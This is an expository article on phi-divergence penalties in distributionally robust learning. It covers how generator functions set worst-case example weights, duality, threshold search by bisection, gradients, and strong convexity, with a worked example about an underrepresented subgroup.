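# Phi-divergence penalties in distributionally robust learning: strong convexity, differentiability and the shape of worst-case weights

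## Training against the worst reweighting of the data

Distributionally robust optimisation is the branch of mathematical optimisation that studies decisions under random conditions whose probability distribution is uncertain. The modeller fixes a family of plausible distributions and looks for the decision that does best under the least favourable one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the field to statistics, operations research and control theory. In machine learning, the decision is a setting of a model's parameters, and the least favourable distribution is often a reweighting of the training set in which some examples count more than others. A phi-divergence measures how far these weights are from equal, and a single convex function φ, called the generator, defines the divergence.

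### What a low average can hide

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ over n examples, where ℓᵢ is large if the model does badly on example i. Every example has weight 1/n, so a group's total weight is proportional to its size.

Suppose that 90 of 100 training examples come from a majority and 10 from a small subgroup, say speakers with an uncommon accent in a speech-recognition data set. Two candidate models have these losses:

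| | Loss on each majority example | Loss on each subgroup example | Average loss | Average if the subgroup were 30% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.290 | 0.670 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.305 | 0.415 |

Ordinary training selects model A, although its loss on the subgroup is twenty times its loss on everyone else. If the model is then used on a population where the subgroup makes up 30%, model A performs much worse than the other model. A modeller who knew the future share could reweight the data to match it. Robust training is meant for cases where nobody knows the share, or even which examples belong to which group.

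### The penalised problem

Give example i a weight qᵢ, with all weights non-negative and summing to one. The set of all such weight vectors is the probability simplex. If the weights could move freely over the simplex, the largest possible weighted loss would put all the weight on the single worst example, which may be nothing more than a labelling error. A penalty prevents this by charging for every departure from equal weights. The robust loss is

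max over q in the simplex of { Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ − λ · (1/n) Σ φ(n qᵢ) }.

The second sum, divided by n, is the phi-divergence of the weights from uniform, and the number λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The worst-case weights are those that attain the maximum, and robust training minimises the whole expression over the model's parameters. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem with the chi-squared generator φ(t) = ½(t − 1)². *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) states it for a general φ and an arbitrary reference distribution, with 1/δ in place of λ.

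With the chi-squared generator and λ = 1, the worst-case weights for model A raise the subgroup's total share from 0.10 to 0.271. The weighted loss is 0.615, the penalty is 0.162, and the robust loss is 0.452. For model B, whose losses are more even, the share rises only to about 0.15 and the robust loss is 0.319. Model B therefore has the lower robust loss, although model A has the lower average loss. This holds for any λ below about 9.9. Above that value, the penalty keeps the weights so close to equal that the robust loss is nearly the plain average, and model A has the lower robust loss. As λ falls towards zero, the robust loss approaches the largest single loss, which is 2.00 for model A and 0.80 for model B.

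A divergence ball replaces the penalty with a hard constraint that takes the maximum only over weights whose divergence from uniform is at most a radius ρ. A Lagrange multiplier on the constraint plays the role of λ, but it depends on the losses, so it changes with the model, whereas the modeller fixes λ in the penalised problem. Levy and colleagues use this connection in their algorithm for the chi-squared ball, which solves the penalised problem and also searches over λ. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a divergence ball, placed around the empirical distribution, which gives each observed example equal probability.

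### Phi-divergences and their conventions

For weights q and a general reference distribution p, the phi-divergence is

D(q‖p) = Σ pᵢ φ(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The likelihood ratio is rᵢ = qᵢ/pᵢ, which equals 2 for an example whose weight has doubled. When the reference is uniform, pᵢ = 1/n and rᵢ = n qᵢ. In the worst case for model A, the ratio is 2.71 for each subgroup example and 0.81 for each majority example.

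The generator φ must be convex, which means that a straight line joining two points of its graph never passes below the graph. It must also satisfy φ(1) = 0, so that unchanged weights have zero divergence. These two requirements ensure that the divergence is non-negative. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average. The ratios average to one under p, so the divergence is at least φ(1) = 0.

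*Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) follows the common practice of setting φ(t) = ∞ for t < 0, so that φ itself rules out negative weights. *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, 2011) also defines the terms in which the reference probability is zero. Such a term is zero if the new weight is zero, and otherwise equals the new weight times the limit of φ(t)/t for large t. This second convention is not needed with a uniform reference over the training examples, because no pᵢ is zero.

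The generator may also be infinite at some positive arguments. Levy and colleagues write conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of the losses, as a penalised problem whose generator is 0 for ratios up to 1/α and infinite beyond, so any reweighting within this cap incurs no penalty. This generator is flat where it is finite, and the generator |t − 1| has a kink at 1, but both satisfy the definition. The definition therefore does not guarantee strong convexity (a minimum amount of upward curvature) or continuous differentiability (a derivative that exists everywhere and has no jumps).

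**The free linear term.** Different generators can define the same divergence. Adding c(t − 1) to φ, for any constant c, adds

Σ pᵢ · c(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = c(Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ) = 0

to the divergence, because both sets of weights sum to one. If φ is differentiable at 1, the choice c = −φ′(1) makes the slope there zero. A convex function lies above its tangent lines, and the tangent at 1 is now the horizontal axis, so φ ≥ 0 everywhere. Csiszár (2008), in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures*, notes that one may therefore assume a non-negative generator without loss of generality.

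The generator of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), is often written as t log t, which has slope 1 at t = 1 and a minimum of about −0.37 near t = 0.37. Subtracting t − 1 gives t log t − t + 1, which is zero at t = 1 and positive elsewhere. The two generators have different graphs but give every set of weights the same penalty.

**Scale.** Multiplying φ by a constant is a real change, but only of units, since it has the same effect as multiplying λ by that constant. A common scale makes generators comparable. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows why the second derivative at 1 is the natural yardstick: for a smooth generator and a large λ, the weighted loss under the worst-case weights is approximately

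average loss + (variance of the losses) / (λ φ″(1)).

Generators with φ″(1) = 1 thus give nearly the same penalty when the weights stay near uniform, and differ only in how they penalize larger moves. In the example, the variance of model A's losses is 0.325, and adding it to the mean loss of 0.290 gives the weighted loss of 0.615. The approximation is exact here because the chi-squared generator is a pure quadratic and no weight has fallen to zero. Levy and colleagues use the generator ½(t − 1)², for which φ″(1) = 1. Ben-Tal and colleagues use (t − 1)², for which φ″(1) = 2, so λ = 1 with the first generator is equivalent to λ = ½ with the second.

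### The order of the arguments

D(q‖p) and D(p‖q) usually differ, so a phi-divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Swapping the arguments is equivalent to replacing φ with its adjoint, t φ(1/t), which is also a valid generator. The adjoint has the same second derivative at 1 as φ, and taking the adjoint again returns φ. A generator equal to its own adjoint gives a symmetric divergence.

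| Divergence of q from p | Generator φ(t) | Adjoint t φ(1/t) | Name in Ben-Tal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t − t + 1 | −log t + t − 1 | Kullback-Leibler |
| Reversed KL | −log t + t − 1 | t log t − t + 1 | Burg entropy |
| Chi-squared | ½(t − 1)² | (t − 1)²/(2t) | Modified χ²-distance |
| Reversed chi-squared | (t − 1)²/(2t) | ½(t − 1)² | χ²-distance |
| Squared Hellinger | 2(√t − 1)² | the same | Hellinger distance |
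| J-divergence | ½(t − 1) log t | the same | J-divergence |
| Variation | \|t − 1\| | the same | Variation distance |

Every generator in the table except the last is scaled so that φ″(1) = 1. The last, |t − 1|, has no second derivative at 1, so it cannot be scaled this way.

The direction of KL matters in practice. For the worst-case weights of model A, KL is 0.117 and reversed KL is 0.090, a modest gap. But if we drop one of 100 equally weighted examples and spread its weight evenly over the rest, KL is about 0.01 and reversed KL is infinite, because −log t has no finite value at t = 0.

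A divergence's name does not reliably indicate its direction. Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, warn that several papers on robust optimisation, including one by Wang, Glynn and Ye, use "Kullback-Leibler divergence" for what the table lists as reversed KL. Yet in a related paper, Love and Bayraksan themselves say that the KL divergence defines Wang, Glynn and Ye's set. The chi-squared names are also inconsistent, since the divergence that Levy and colleagues call χ² is the "modified" one in the older list. Notation varies too, and both Ben-Tal and colleagues and Love and Bayraksan write p for the uncertain weights and q for the reference, the opposite of the usage here. It is safer to check that the distribution in the denominator of the ratio is the reference.

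### The conjugate

One more function accompanies every generator. The conjugate of φ is

φ∗(s) = sup over t ≥ 0 of { s t − φ(t) }.

The conjugate φ*(s) is the supremum of st − φ(t) over t ≥ 0, where s is the reward per unit of the ratio t and φ(t) is the penalty for that ratio. Some sources take the supremum over all real t, which makes no difference when φ is infinite below zero.

For the chi-squared generator, the best ratio is t = 1 + s when s ≥ −1 and t = 0 when s < −1. The conjugate is therefore s + s²/2 when s ≥ −1 and −½ when s < −1. For the KL generator t log t − t + 1, the best ratio is eˢ and the conjugate is eˢ − 1. In both cases, the derivative of the conjugate is the best ratio.

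The penalised problem takes this same form for each example. After division by λ, the term for example i is rᵢℓᵢ/λ − φ(rᵢ), where rᵢ is its ratio. Only the requirement that the ratios average to one links the examples. To meet it, a single threshold η is subtracted from every loss. The derivative of φ∗ turns each scaled loss (ℓᵢ − η)/λ into a ratio, and η is set so that the resulting weights sum to one.

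The threshold also explains a discrepancy between published formulas. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), on training language models to follow human preferences, gives t log t as its example of a generator, whose conjugate is eˢ⁻¹ rather than eˢ − 1. Adding c(t − 1) to φ changes the conjugate from φ∗(s) to φ∗(s − c) + c. This changes the threshold by −λc and leaves the worst-case weights the same.

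### Origins

Phi-divergences, often called f-divergences, came out of probability theory. In 1959 Yuri Linnik published an information-theoretic proof of the central limit theorem. According to Csiszár, in *Stochastics*, Alfréd Rényi hoped to simplify that difficult proof with a different measure of information. He did not succeed, but in 1961, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, he applied the method to an easier problem. He showed that a Markov chain with positive transition probabilities converges to its stationary distribution, using the fact that the KL divergence between the chain's current distribution and the stationary one never rises from one step to the next. He remarked that the proof would work as well with any function f for which x f(x) is strictly convex.

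Rényi had not named or defined a general class, but his remark led Imre Csiszár to do so in 1963, for arbitrary convex functions. Morimoto studied the same divergences that year in a paper on Markov processes, and Ali and Silvey arrived at them independently in 1966.

Robust optimisation adopted phi-divergences much later. Kuhn and colleagues credit Herbert Scarf with the first distributionally robust model, a 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Early work used similar families, which contain every distribution with the given moments. Because very different distributions can share the same moments, these families include implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. In 2013 Ben-Tal and colleagues instead used neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, measuring nearness with phi-divergences. Wang, Glynn and Ye published a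 related approach in 2016.

Ben-Tal and colleagues had a statistical reason for the choice. Suppose N observations fall into m categories, and φ is twice continuously differentiable near 1 with φ″(1) = 1. Then a ball around the observed frequencies contains the true distribution with probability about 95% if its radius is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2N. For ten categories and 1,000 observations, the radius is about 0.0085. The approximation relies on N growing while m stays fixed. In machine learning, each training example is usually its own category, so m grows as fast as N and the calculation no longer justifies a particular radius or the corresponding λ.

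## How the generator turns losses into weights

For a fixed λ, the worst-case weights depend only on the losses and the generator. Finding all n weights reduces to searching for a single number, the threshold η. The same calculation gives the gradient for training the model.

### From the Lagrangian to the weights

In terms of the ratios rᵢ = n qᵢ, the robust loss is the maximum of

(1/n) Σ [rᵢ ℓᵢ − λ φ(rᵢ)]

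over non-negative ratios that average to one. A Lagrange multiplier η turns the averaging condition into a price per unit of ratio:

L(r, η) = (1/n) Σ [rᵢ ℓᵢ − λ φ(rᵢ)] + η (1 − (1/n) Σ rᵢ)

= η + (1/n) Σ [rᵢ (ℓᵢ − η) − λ φ(rᵢ)].

If the ratios average to one, the added term is zero and L equals the original objective. For a fixed η, each square bracket in the last line contains only one ratio, so the problem splits into n separate one-variable problems.

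Suppose that φ is differentiable for t > 0 and strictly convex, so that its slope φ′ always increases. If the best ratio for example i is positive, the derivative of its bracket is zero there:

ℓᵢ − η = λ φ′(rᵢ).

The left side is the gain from slightly increasing the weight on example i, minus η, and the right side is the resulting increase in the penalty. Because φ′ is strictly increasing, at most one ratio satisfies the equation.

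Let φ′(0) be the limit of φ′(t) as t falls to zero. If ℓᵢ − η ≤ λ φ′(0), the bracket decreases for every t > 0, so the best ratio is zero. The chi-squared generator ½(t − 1)² has φ′(0) = −1, so an example whose loss is at least λ below the threshold η gets zero weight. The KL generator has φ′(0) = −∞, so every example keeps some weight.

A generator's slope can also be bounded above as the ratio t grows. The squared Hellinger generator 2(√t − 1)² has slope 2 − 2/√t, which is always less than 2. If a loss exceeded the threshold η by 2λ or more, its bracket would grow without bound as t grew. For this generator, η must therefore be greater than ℓmax − 2λ, where ℓmax is the largest loss.

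The conjugate φ∗ covers all these cases in one formula:

rᵢ = φ∗′((ℓᵢ − η)/λ), and qᵢ = rᵢ/n.

Let t be the ratio that attains the supremum in φ∗(s). For any h, t is also a candidate in the supremum that defines φ∗(s + h), so φ∗(s + h) ≥ (s + h)t − φ(t) = φ∗(s) + ht. A line of slope t therefore touches φ∗ at s and never passes above it, so if φ∗ has a derivative at s, that derivative must be t.

Some papers write the zero-weight case explicitly. Roulet, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences*, study how a classifier turns class scores into probabilities. This is the same maximisation, with scores in place of the scaled losses ℓᵢ/λ. They take the conjugate over all real t and write the ratio as φ∗′(max{s, φ′(0)}). With the generator ½(t² − 1), for instance, their φ∗′(s) is s, which would give negative weights for negative s. Since φ′(0) = 0,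 the maximum replaces those values with zero. The formula above needs no maximum because its φ∗ is defined with t ≥ 0.

### The dual problem

For a given η, the largest value of each bracket is λ φ∗((ℓᵢ − η)/λ). Maximising the brackets separately ignores the averaging condition, so the result can only be too large. Hence, for every η,

robust loss ≤ η + (λ/n) Σ φ∗((ℓᵢ − η)/λ).

Strong duality is the statement that the best of these upper bounds is exact:

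robust loss = min over η of { η + (λ/n) Σ φ∗((ℓᵢ − η)/λ) }.

The proof for a strictly convex generator uses the derivative of the right-hand side with respect to η, which is 1 − (1/n) Σ φ∗′((ℓᵢ − η)/λ), or one minus the average ratio. This derivative is zero exactly when the ratios average to one. At that η, the ratios are admissible weights and L equals the original objective, so the weights attain the upper bound. The threshold that minimises the dual is therefore the one that makes the weights sum to one.

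With finitely many examples, strong duality holds if φ is convex, finite on an interval around 1 and lower semicontinuous. Lower semicontinuity rules out a generator whose value at an end-point is higher than its limit there. Under these conditions, equal weights lie strictly inside the region where the penalty is finite, and the standard duality theorem for concave maximisation under linear constraints applies. φ need not be strictly convex or differentiable, so the CVaR generator with α < 1, which is flat, and |t − 1|, which has a kink, both qualify.

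Chouzenoux, Gérard and Pesquet (2019), in *General Risk Measures for Robust Machine Learning*, derive the dual from the theory of financial risk measures, again without assuming strict convexity or differentiability. They also note that worst-case weights always exist because the simplex is closed and bounded. They divide the problem by λ, so their minimum is the robust loss divided by λ and their threshold is η/λ.

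With infinitely many possible examples, the existence of a worst-case distribution must be proved or assumed separately. In *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, Wang, Gao and Xie (2024) allow every small perturbation of a training input and take the uniform distribution over these perturbations as the reference. They prove the dual formula for every λ > 0, but to write down a worst-case distribution they also assume that some threshold makes the ratios average to one.

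The dual also shows that robust training is a convex problem when every ℓᵢ is convex in the model's parameters. Ratios are never negative, so φ∗ never decreases, and the dual expression is then convex in the parameters and η together. A modeller can therefore minimise over both at the same time. Minimising over η alone leaves a convex function of the parameters, so the robust loss is still convex for models such as logistic regression.

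### Finding the threshold

It remains to solve one equation in one unknown:

(1/n) Σ φ∗′((ℓᵢ − η)/λ) = 1.

Raising η lowers every scaled loss, so the left side of the equation never increases as η grows. This makes the equation well suited to bisection, which starts with an interval that contains the solution, evaluates the left side at the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the solution, and repeats.

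Roulet and colleagues give a starting interval that works for any strictly convex, differentiable generator. For equal reference weights it runs

from ℓmax − λ φ′(n) to ℓmax − λ φ′(1).

At the lower end, the example with the largest loss has ratio n, and that alone makes the average ratio at least 1. At the upper end, no ratio exceeds 1, so the average is at most 1. If the generator has φ′(1) = 0, the upper end equals the largest loss.

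In the earlier example, model A has a loss of 0.10 on 90 examples and 2.00 on the other 10. For the squared Hellinger generator, φ′(100) = 1.8, so with λ = 1 the search starts on the interval from 0.20 to 2.00.

| Step | Interval for η | Midpoint | Average ratio at midpoint | Half kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 to 2.000 | 1.100 | 0.731 | lower |
| 2 | 0.200 to 1.100 | 0.650 | 1.500 | upper |
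| 3 | 0.650 to 1.100 | 0.875 | 0.990 | lower |
| 4 | 0.650 to 0.875 | 0.7625 | 1.196 | upper |

The midpoints converge to η ≈ 0.868. Each subgroup example then has a ratio of 5.30 and each majority example 0.52, which gives the subgroup 53% of the weight. The dual expression is 0.664 at the first midpoint and 0.6294 at the third, which matches its value at the solution to four decimal places. The dual is flat near its minimum, so a small error in η hardly affects the robust loss. It affects the weights more, and at the third midpoint they sum to 0.990 instead of 1.

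Wang and colleagues bound both errors. Let w be the width of the starting interval, and let κ > 0 be a lower bound on the curvature φ″. Halving the interval ½ log₂(w²/(2κλε)) times, rounded up, brings the robust loss within ε of its true value and every weight within (1/n)√(2ε/(κλ)) of its exact value. For model A with the chi-squared generator and λ = 1, their starting interval runs from 0.10 to 3.00. Twelve halvings give the robust loss to within one millionth and each weight to within about 0.000015.

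The lower end of their search interval is the smallest loss, which is safe only if φ′(1) = 0. The same paper writes its quadratic penalty as ½(t² − 1), whose slope at 1 is 1. With that form and λ = 1, the threshold for model A is −0.71, below the smallest loss of 0.10, so the search would settle on the wrong end-point. Subtracting φ′(1)(t − 1) from the generator before searching fixes this without changing the weights.

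Some generators make bisection unnecessary. With KL, η factors out of the exponential weights and has a closed form. With chi-squared, the ratios are linear in the loss wherever they are positive, and the examples with positive weight are those with the largest losses. After sorting the losses, one can try each number of positive weights, solve a linear equation for η, and stop when exactly that many losses exceed the resulting threshold. CVaR also needs only a sort. Levy and colleagues still use bisection in their code for the chi-squared penalty because it is simple and numerically stable.

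Newton's method usually converges faster than bisection near a solution, but it uses the slope of φ∗′, which for chi-squared jumps where weights reach zero. Roulet and colleagues cite this kind of failure as a drawback of an earlier Newton algorithm, which also had no guarantee of convergence. Bisection only needs the average ratio to fall as η rises.

Each halving takes one pass over n numbers, so the search takes on the order of n log(1/ε) operations, compared with n log n for sorting. Wang and colleagues observe that the closed form for KL takes on the order of n operations, so a general generator adds only a logarithmic factor. Computing the losses and their gradients usually takes far more computation. If the model has d parameters, combining n gradients takes on the order of nd operations, according to Levy and colleagues, which is more than the search takes once d is large compared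 with log(1/ε).

When Roulet and colleagues replaced the usual exponential formula with their bisection, using a generator between KL and chi-squared, the running time of an image classifier, ResNet18, stayed about the same. *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025) adopts the same bisection and starting interval. The main computational burden in robust training is that exact weights require the current loss of every training example. Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui (2024) point out in *DRAGO* that a single gradient step therefore takes as much computation as a step of full-batch gradient descent. Computing the weights from a small batch introduces a bias.

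During training, the previous threshold η is a good place to start the next search. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* (Carmon and Hausler, 2022) shows that η changes by no more than the largest change in any loss. If no loss changes by more than δ, then raising the threshold to η + δ leaves every scaled loss no higher than before. The average ratio is then at most one, so the new threshold cannot lie above η + δ. The same argument in reverse shows that it cannot lie below η − δ. The next search therefore only needs to cover the interval from η − δ to η + δ.

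### The gradient of the robust loss

Training changes the model's parameters θ, which change the losses, which change the worst-case weights. One might expect the gradient of the robust loss to include a term for the movement of the weights. It does not:

∇ robust loss = Σ qᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ),

where the qᵢ are the worst-case weights at the current θ. A robust gradient step is thus an ordinary gradient step with unequal weights on the examples, and the code never has to differentiate through the search for η.

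The missing term is zero if the weights vary smoothly with θ. The chain rule then adds Σ (ℓᵢ − λφ′(rᵢ)) ∇qᵢ to the gradient. The factor in brackets equals η for every example with positive weight, by the stationarity condition, and an example whose weight stays at zero contributes nothing. The extra term is therefore η Σ ∇qᵢ, which is zero because the weights always sum to one.

Danskin's theorem, a standard result on the derivatives of maxima, gives the same formula without assuming that the weights vary smoothly. Let F(θ) = max over q of G(θ, q), where q ranges over a closed, bounded set and both G and its gradient in θ are continuous. If a single q attains the maximum at θ, then F is differentiable there, and its gradient is the gradient of G in θ with q held fixed at that maximizer. In robust training, G is the weighted loss minus the penalty. The penalty does not depend on θ, so the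 gradient of F is the weighted sum of the example gradients. The losses must be continuously differentiable but need not be convex, so the theorem also covers neural networks with smooth losses.

Whether the worst-case weights are unique affects whether the robust loss is differentiable. Suppose two examples have losses θ and −θ for a real number θ. CVaR with α = ½ allows all the weight to go to the worse example, so the robust loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 the losses are tied and every split of the weight is a worst case. The weighted gradient can then be anything from −1 to 1, depending on the split, and |θ| has no derivative there. With the chi-squared generator and λ = 1, the weights are (1 + θ)/2 and (1 − θ)/2 for θ between −1 and 1. They are unique, the weighted gradient is θ, and the robust loss is the smooth function θ²/2.

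The worst-case weights are unique if φ is strictly convex. If two different sets of weights both attained the maximum, their midpoint would have the average of their weighted losses but less than the average of their penalties, so its objective would exceed the maximum. Wang and colleagues assume strong convexity at this step, which is more than uniqueness requires. φ also need not be differentiable for the robust loss to have a gradient, because Danskin's theorem uses only the derivatives of the losses. If the worst-case weights are not unique but the losses are convex, any worst-case weights still give a subgradient, the slope of a plane that touches the robust loss from below. Levy and colleagues use such subgradients for CVaR.

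### Reading the curve from loss to weight

The function φ∗′ maps the scaled loss (ℓᵢ − η)/λ to the ratio rᵢ. It is nondecreasing, so an example with a higher loss never has a lower weight. If φ′(1) = 0, then φ∗′(0) = 1, so an example whose loss equals the threshold η keeps its original weight, while examples with higher losses gain weight and those with lower losses lose it. Adding a constant to every loss shifts η by the same constant and leaves the weights unchanged. Multiplying λ and every loss by the same factor also leaves the weights unchanged, so λ sets the unit for differences in loss.

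Every choice of generator is a choice of this curve. A flat stretch of φ makes the curve jump, as under CVaR, where the ratio leaps from 0 to 1/α at the threshold. A kink in φ makes the curve flat, so that examples with different losses receive the same weight. Where φ is twice differentiable with positive curvature and the ratio is positive, the slope of the curve is

φ∗″(s) = 1/φ″(r), with r = φ∗′(s).

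Generators with φ″(1) = 1 therefore all have a slope of 1 at the threshold and give roughly rᵢ = 1 + (ℓᵢ − η)/λ for losses close to η, but they can differ greatly for losses further away. For model A with λ = 1, the chi-squared generator, whose curvature is 1 everywhere, gives the subgroup 27% of the weight. Under the squared Hellinger generator, the subgroup's ratio is 5.30, where the curvature t^(−3/2) has fallen to 0.082 and the slope is about 12. If the loss of one subgroup example rose by 0.01 with η held fixed, its ratio would therefore rise by about 0.12, compared with 0.01 under chi-squared.

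## Strong convexity: definition, measurement and consequences

The curve from scaled loss to ratio has slope 1/φ″(r), so a tiny change in one loss can move a lot of weight wherever φ″ is close to zero. Strong convexity prevents this by requiring the generator's curvature to be at least a positive constant κ, called the modulus. Rai and Kumar (2026), in *Jensen-Mercer-type Inequalities and Strongly f-Divergences*, credit the concept to a 1966 paper by Boris Polyak on constrained optimisation.

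### Three definitions and a test

Let φ be a function on an interval and let κ > 0. Then φ is strongly convex on the interval with modulus κ if, for any two points x and y in it and any u between 0 and 1,

φ((1 − u)x + uy) ≤ (1 − u)φ(x) + uφ(y) − (κ/2) u(1 − u)(x − y)².

Without the last term, this condition is ordinary convexity. The last term requires the chord to lie above the graph by a margin, which is at least κ(x − y)²/8 at the midpoint.

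An equivalent definition is that φ(t) − κt²/2 is still convex. Another is that the slope grows at least at rate κ:

φ′(t) ≥ φ′(s) + κ(t − s) whenever t > s,

with the right-hand derivative in place of φ′ at a kink. Melbourne (2020), in *Strongly Convex Divergences*, reduces all three to the classical facts about convex functions. For the function t², the chord exceeds the graph by exactly u(1 − u)(x − y)². Subtracting κt²/2 from φ therefore uses up exactly the required margin and leaves the ordinary chord inequality. It also subtracts κt from the slope, and a function is convex exactly when its slope never decreases.

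A twice differentiable φ is strongly convex with modulus κ > 0 if and only if φ″(t) ≥ κ throughout the interval. The best modulus is the infimum of φ″ over the interval. Strong convexity does not require differentiability. For example, |t − 1| + ½(t − 1)² has a kink at t = 1 but is strongly convex with modulus 1, because its slope increases at rate 1 on either side of the kink and jumps upwards at it.

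Published moduli can differ by a factor of two because papers define the modulus differently. Rai and Kumar require f(x) − cx² to be convex, so their c is κ/2. For the KL generator on ratios up to M, Melbourne gives the modulus as 1/M and Rai and Kumar give 1/(2M). Multiplying φ by a constant multiplies κ by the same constant, while adding a multiple of t − 1 leaves κ unchanged. If φ″(1) = 1, κ cannot exceed 1 on any interval with 1 in its interior.

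### Convex, strictly convex and strongly convex

A strictly convex function lies strictly below each of its chords except at the endpoints, but the gap may be arbitrarily small. The generator |t − 1| is convex but not strictly convex, because it is a straight line on either side of 1. The generator (t − 1)⁴ is strictly convex, but its second derivative, 12(t − 1)², is zero at t = 1, so it is not strongly convex on any interval containing 1. The chi-squared generator ½(t − 1)² has second derivative 1 everywhere, so it is strongly convex with κ = 1.

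The squared Hellinger generator 2(√t − 1)² is strictly convex but not strongly convex on all positive numbers, because its curvature t^(−3/2) is always positive but approaches zero as t grows. Its strong convexity modulus is 1/8 on ratios up to 4 and 1/1000 on ratios up to 100. A statement that a divergence is strongly convex is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the interval.

### Which interval matters

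With n examples and a uniform reference, no weight exceeds 1, so every ratio lies between 0 and n, and a modulus κ on [0, n] is enough. Any generator whose second derivative is continuous and positive for t > 0, and does not approach zero as t falls to zero, has such a modulus. However, κ may shrink as n grows.

For an unbounded population, such as all possible inputs to a model, the ratio of two probability densities can be arbitrarily large, so the modulus must hold on all positive numbers. Melbourne notes that a generator with such a modulus grows at least quadratically. Of the seven generators tabulated earlier, only ½(t − 1)² grows that fast. Lugosi and Neu (2022), in *Generalization Bounds via Convex Analysis*, use strongly convex divergences to bound the gap between training and test error. They found no satisfying general way to establish strong convexity for phi-divergences, and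 describe their own sufficient conditions as "rather limiting".

Swapping the arguments of a divergence also changes the modulus. Melbourne gives the rule that if φ has modulus κ on [a, b], its adjoint tφ(1/t) has modulus κa³ on [1/b, 1/a]. The chi-squared generator has modulus 1 everywhere, but its adjoint has modulus only 1/n³ on ratios up to n, which is one millionth for 100 examples.

The relevant interval can also be much shorter than [0, n]. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2023) combines a divergence penalty with a restricted set of weights. In one of its sets, the CVaR set with α = ½, no ratio exceeds 2. It is then enough for the penalty to be strongly convex on [0, 2], where the modulus for KL is ½ regardless of the number of examples.

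Bounded losses have a similar effect without any cap. If φ′(1) = 0, the threshold η is at least the smallest loss, so when the losses span a range B, every positive ratio satisfies φ′(rᵢ) = (ℓᵢ − η)/λ ≤ B/λ. For KL this means rᵢ ≤ exp(B/λ), which does not depend on n.

### From the generator to the penalty

The generator is a function of one ratio, but the worst-case weights come from a penalty on the whole vector q:

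Ω(q) = (λ/n) Σ φ(n qᵢ).

If φ has modulus κ on [0, n], then Ω is strongly convex with modulus λnκ in the Euclidean norm ‖q‖, the square root of Σ qᵢ². To prove this, subtract κ(nqᵢ)²/2 from each φ(nqᵢ). What remains is convex in qᵢ, and so is the sum. The total subtracted is

(λ/n) · (κ/2) · n² Σ qᵢ² = (λnκ/2) ‖q‖².

Thus Ω(q) minus (λnκ/2)‖q‖² is convex, so Ω is strongly convex with constant λnκ by the definition for functions of several variables. Squaring the ratios gives a factor of n², and averaging divides it by n, which leaves n. Mehta and colleagues prove the same result from the chord inequality, as do Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020) in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*.

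### Unique weights and a differentiable loss

Write J(q) for the weighted loss minus the penalty, and m for λnκ. The weighted loss is linear in q, so it has no effect on the curvature of J. Let q̂ be a maximiser of J and let q be any other weights, at Euclidean distance d from q̂. A point a fraction u of the way from q̂ to q cannot have a higher objective than q̂, so the chord inequality gives

J(q̂) ≥ (1 − u)J(q̂) + uJ(q) + (m/2) u(1 − u) d².

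Cancelling common terms, dividing by u and letting u fall to zero leaves

J(q̂) − J(q) ≥ (m/2) d².

If q is also a maximiser, the left side is zero, so d must be zero and the worst-case weights are unique. By the same inequality, any weights whose objective is within ε of the maximum lie within √(2ε/(λnκ)) of the worst-case weights.

The robust loss is then differentiable by Danskin's theorem, and its gradient with respect to the n losses is the vector of worst-case weights.

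### How fast the weights can change

Suppose the losses change from ℓ to ℓ′ and the worst-case weights from q to q′. Apply the last inequality once with the old losses and once with the new ones, then add the results. The penalties cancel, leaving

Σ (qᵢ − q′ᵢ)(ℓᵢ − ℓ′ᵢ) ≥ λnκ ‖q − q′‖².

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most ‖q − q′‖ ‖ℓ − ℓ′‖. Dividing by ‖q − q′‖ gives the Lipschitz bound

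‖q − q′‖ ≤ ‖ℓ − ℓ′‖ / (λnκ).

The weights are the gradient of the robust loss with respect to the losses, so this bound also shows that the robust loss is a smooth function of the losses. Lugosi and Neu prove a version for general norms by a similar argument that uses subgradients. Mehta and colleagues take the bound from a 2005 theorem by Yurii Nesterov.

In the earlier case of 90 majority examples and 10 subgroup examples, moving from model A to model B raises each majority loss by 0.15 and lowers each subgroup loss by 1.20, a Euclidean change of 4.053. With the chi-squared generator and λ = 1, the bound on the change in weights is 0.04053, and the actual change is 0.0405. The bound is slightly larger because it includes the 0.015 rise in the average loss, and a shift common to all losses does not affect the weights. Subtracting this average change from the loss changes first makes the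 bound exact.

Training algorithms need this stability because they rarely have an up-to-date loss for every example. Prospect, the algorithm of Mehta and colleagues, keeps a table of losses and updates one entry per step. Fidon and colleagues likewise store the most recent loss computed for each example. If the stored losses are off by δ in Euclidean norm, the weights are off by at most δ/(λnκ). The same bound limits how far the weights move in one training step. If no loss changes by more than G times the distance the parameters move, the weights move by at most G/(√n λκ) times that distance.

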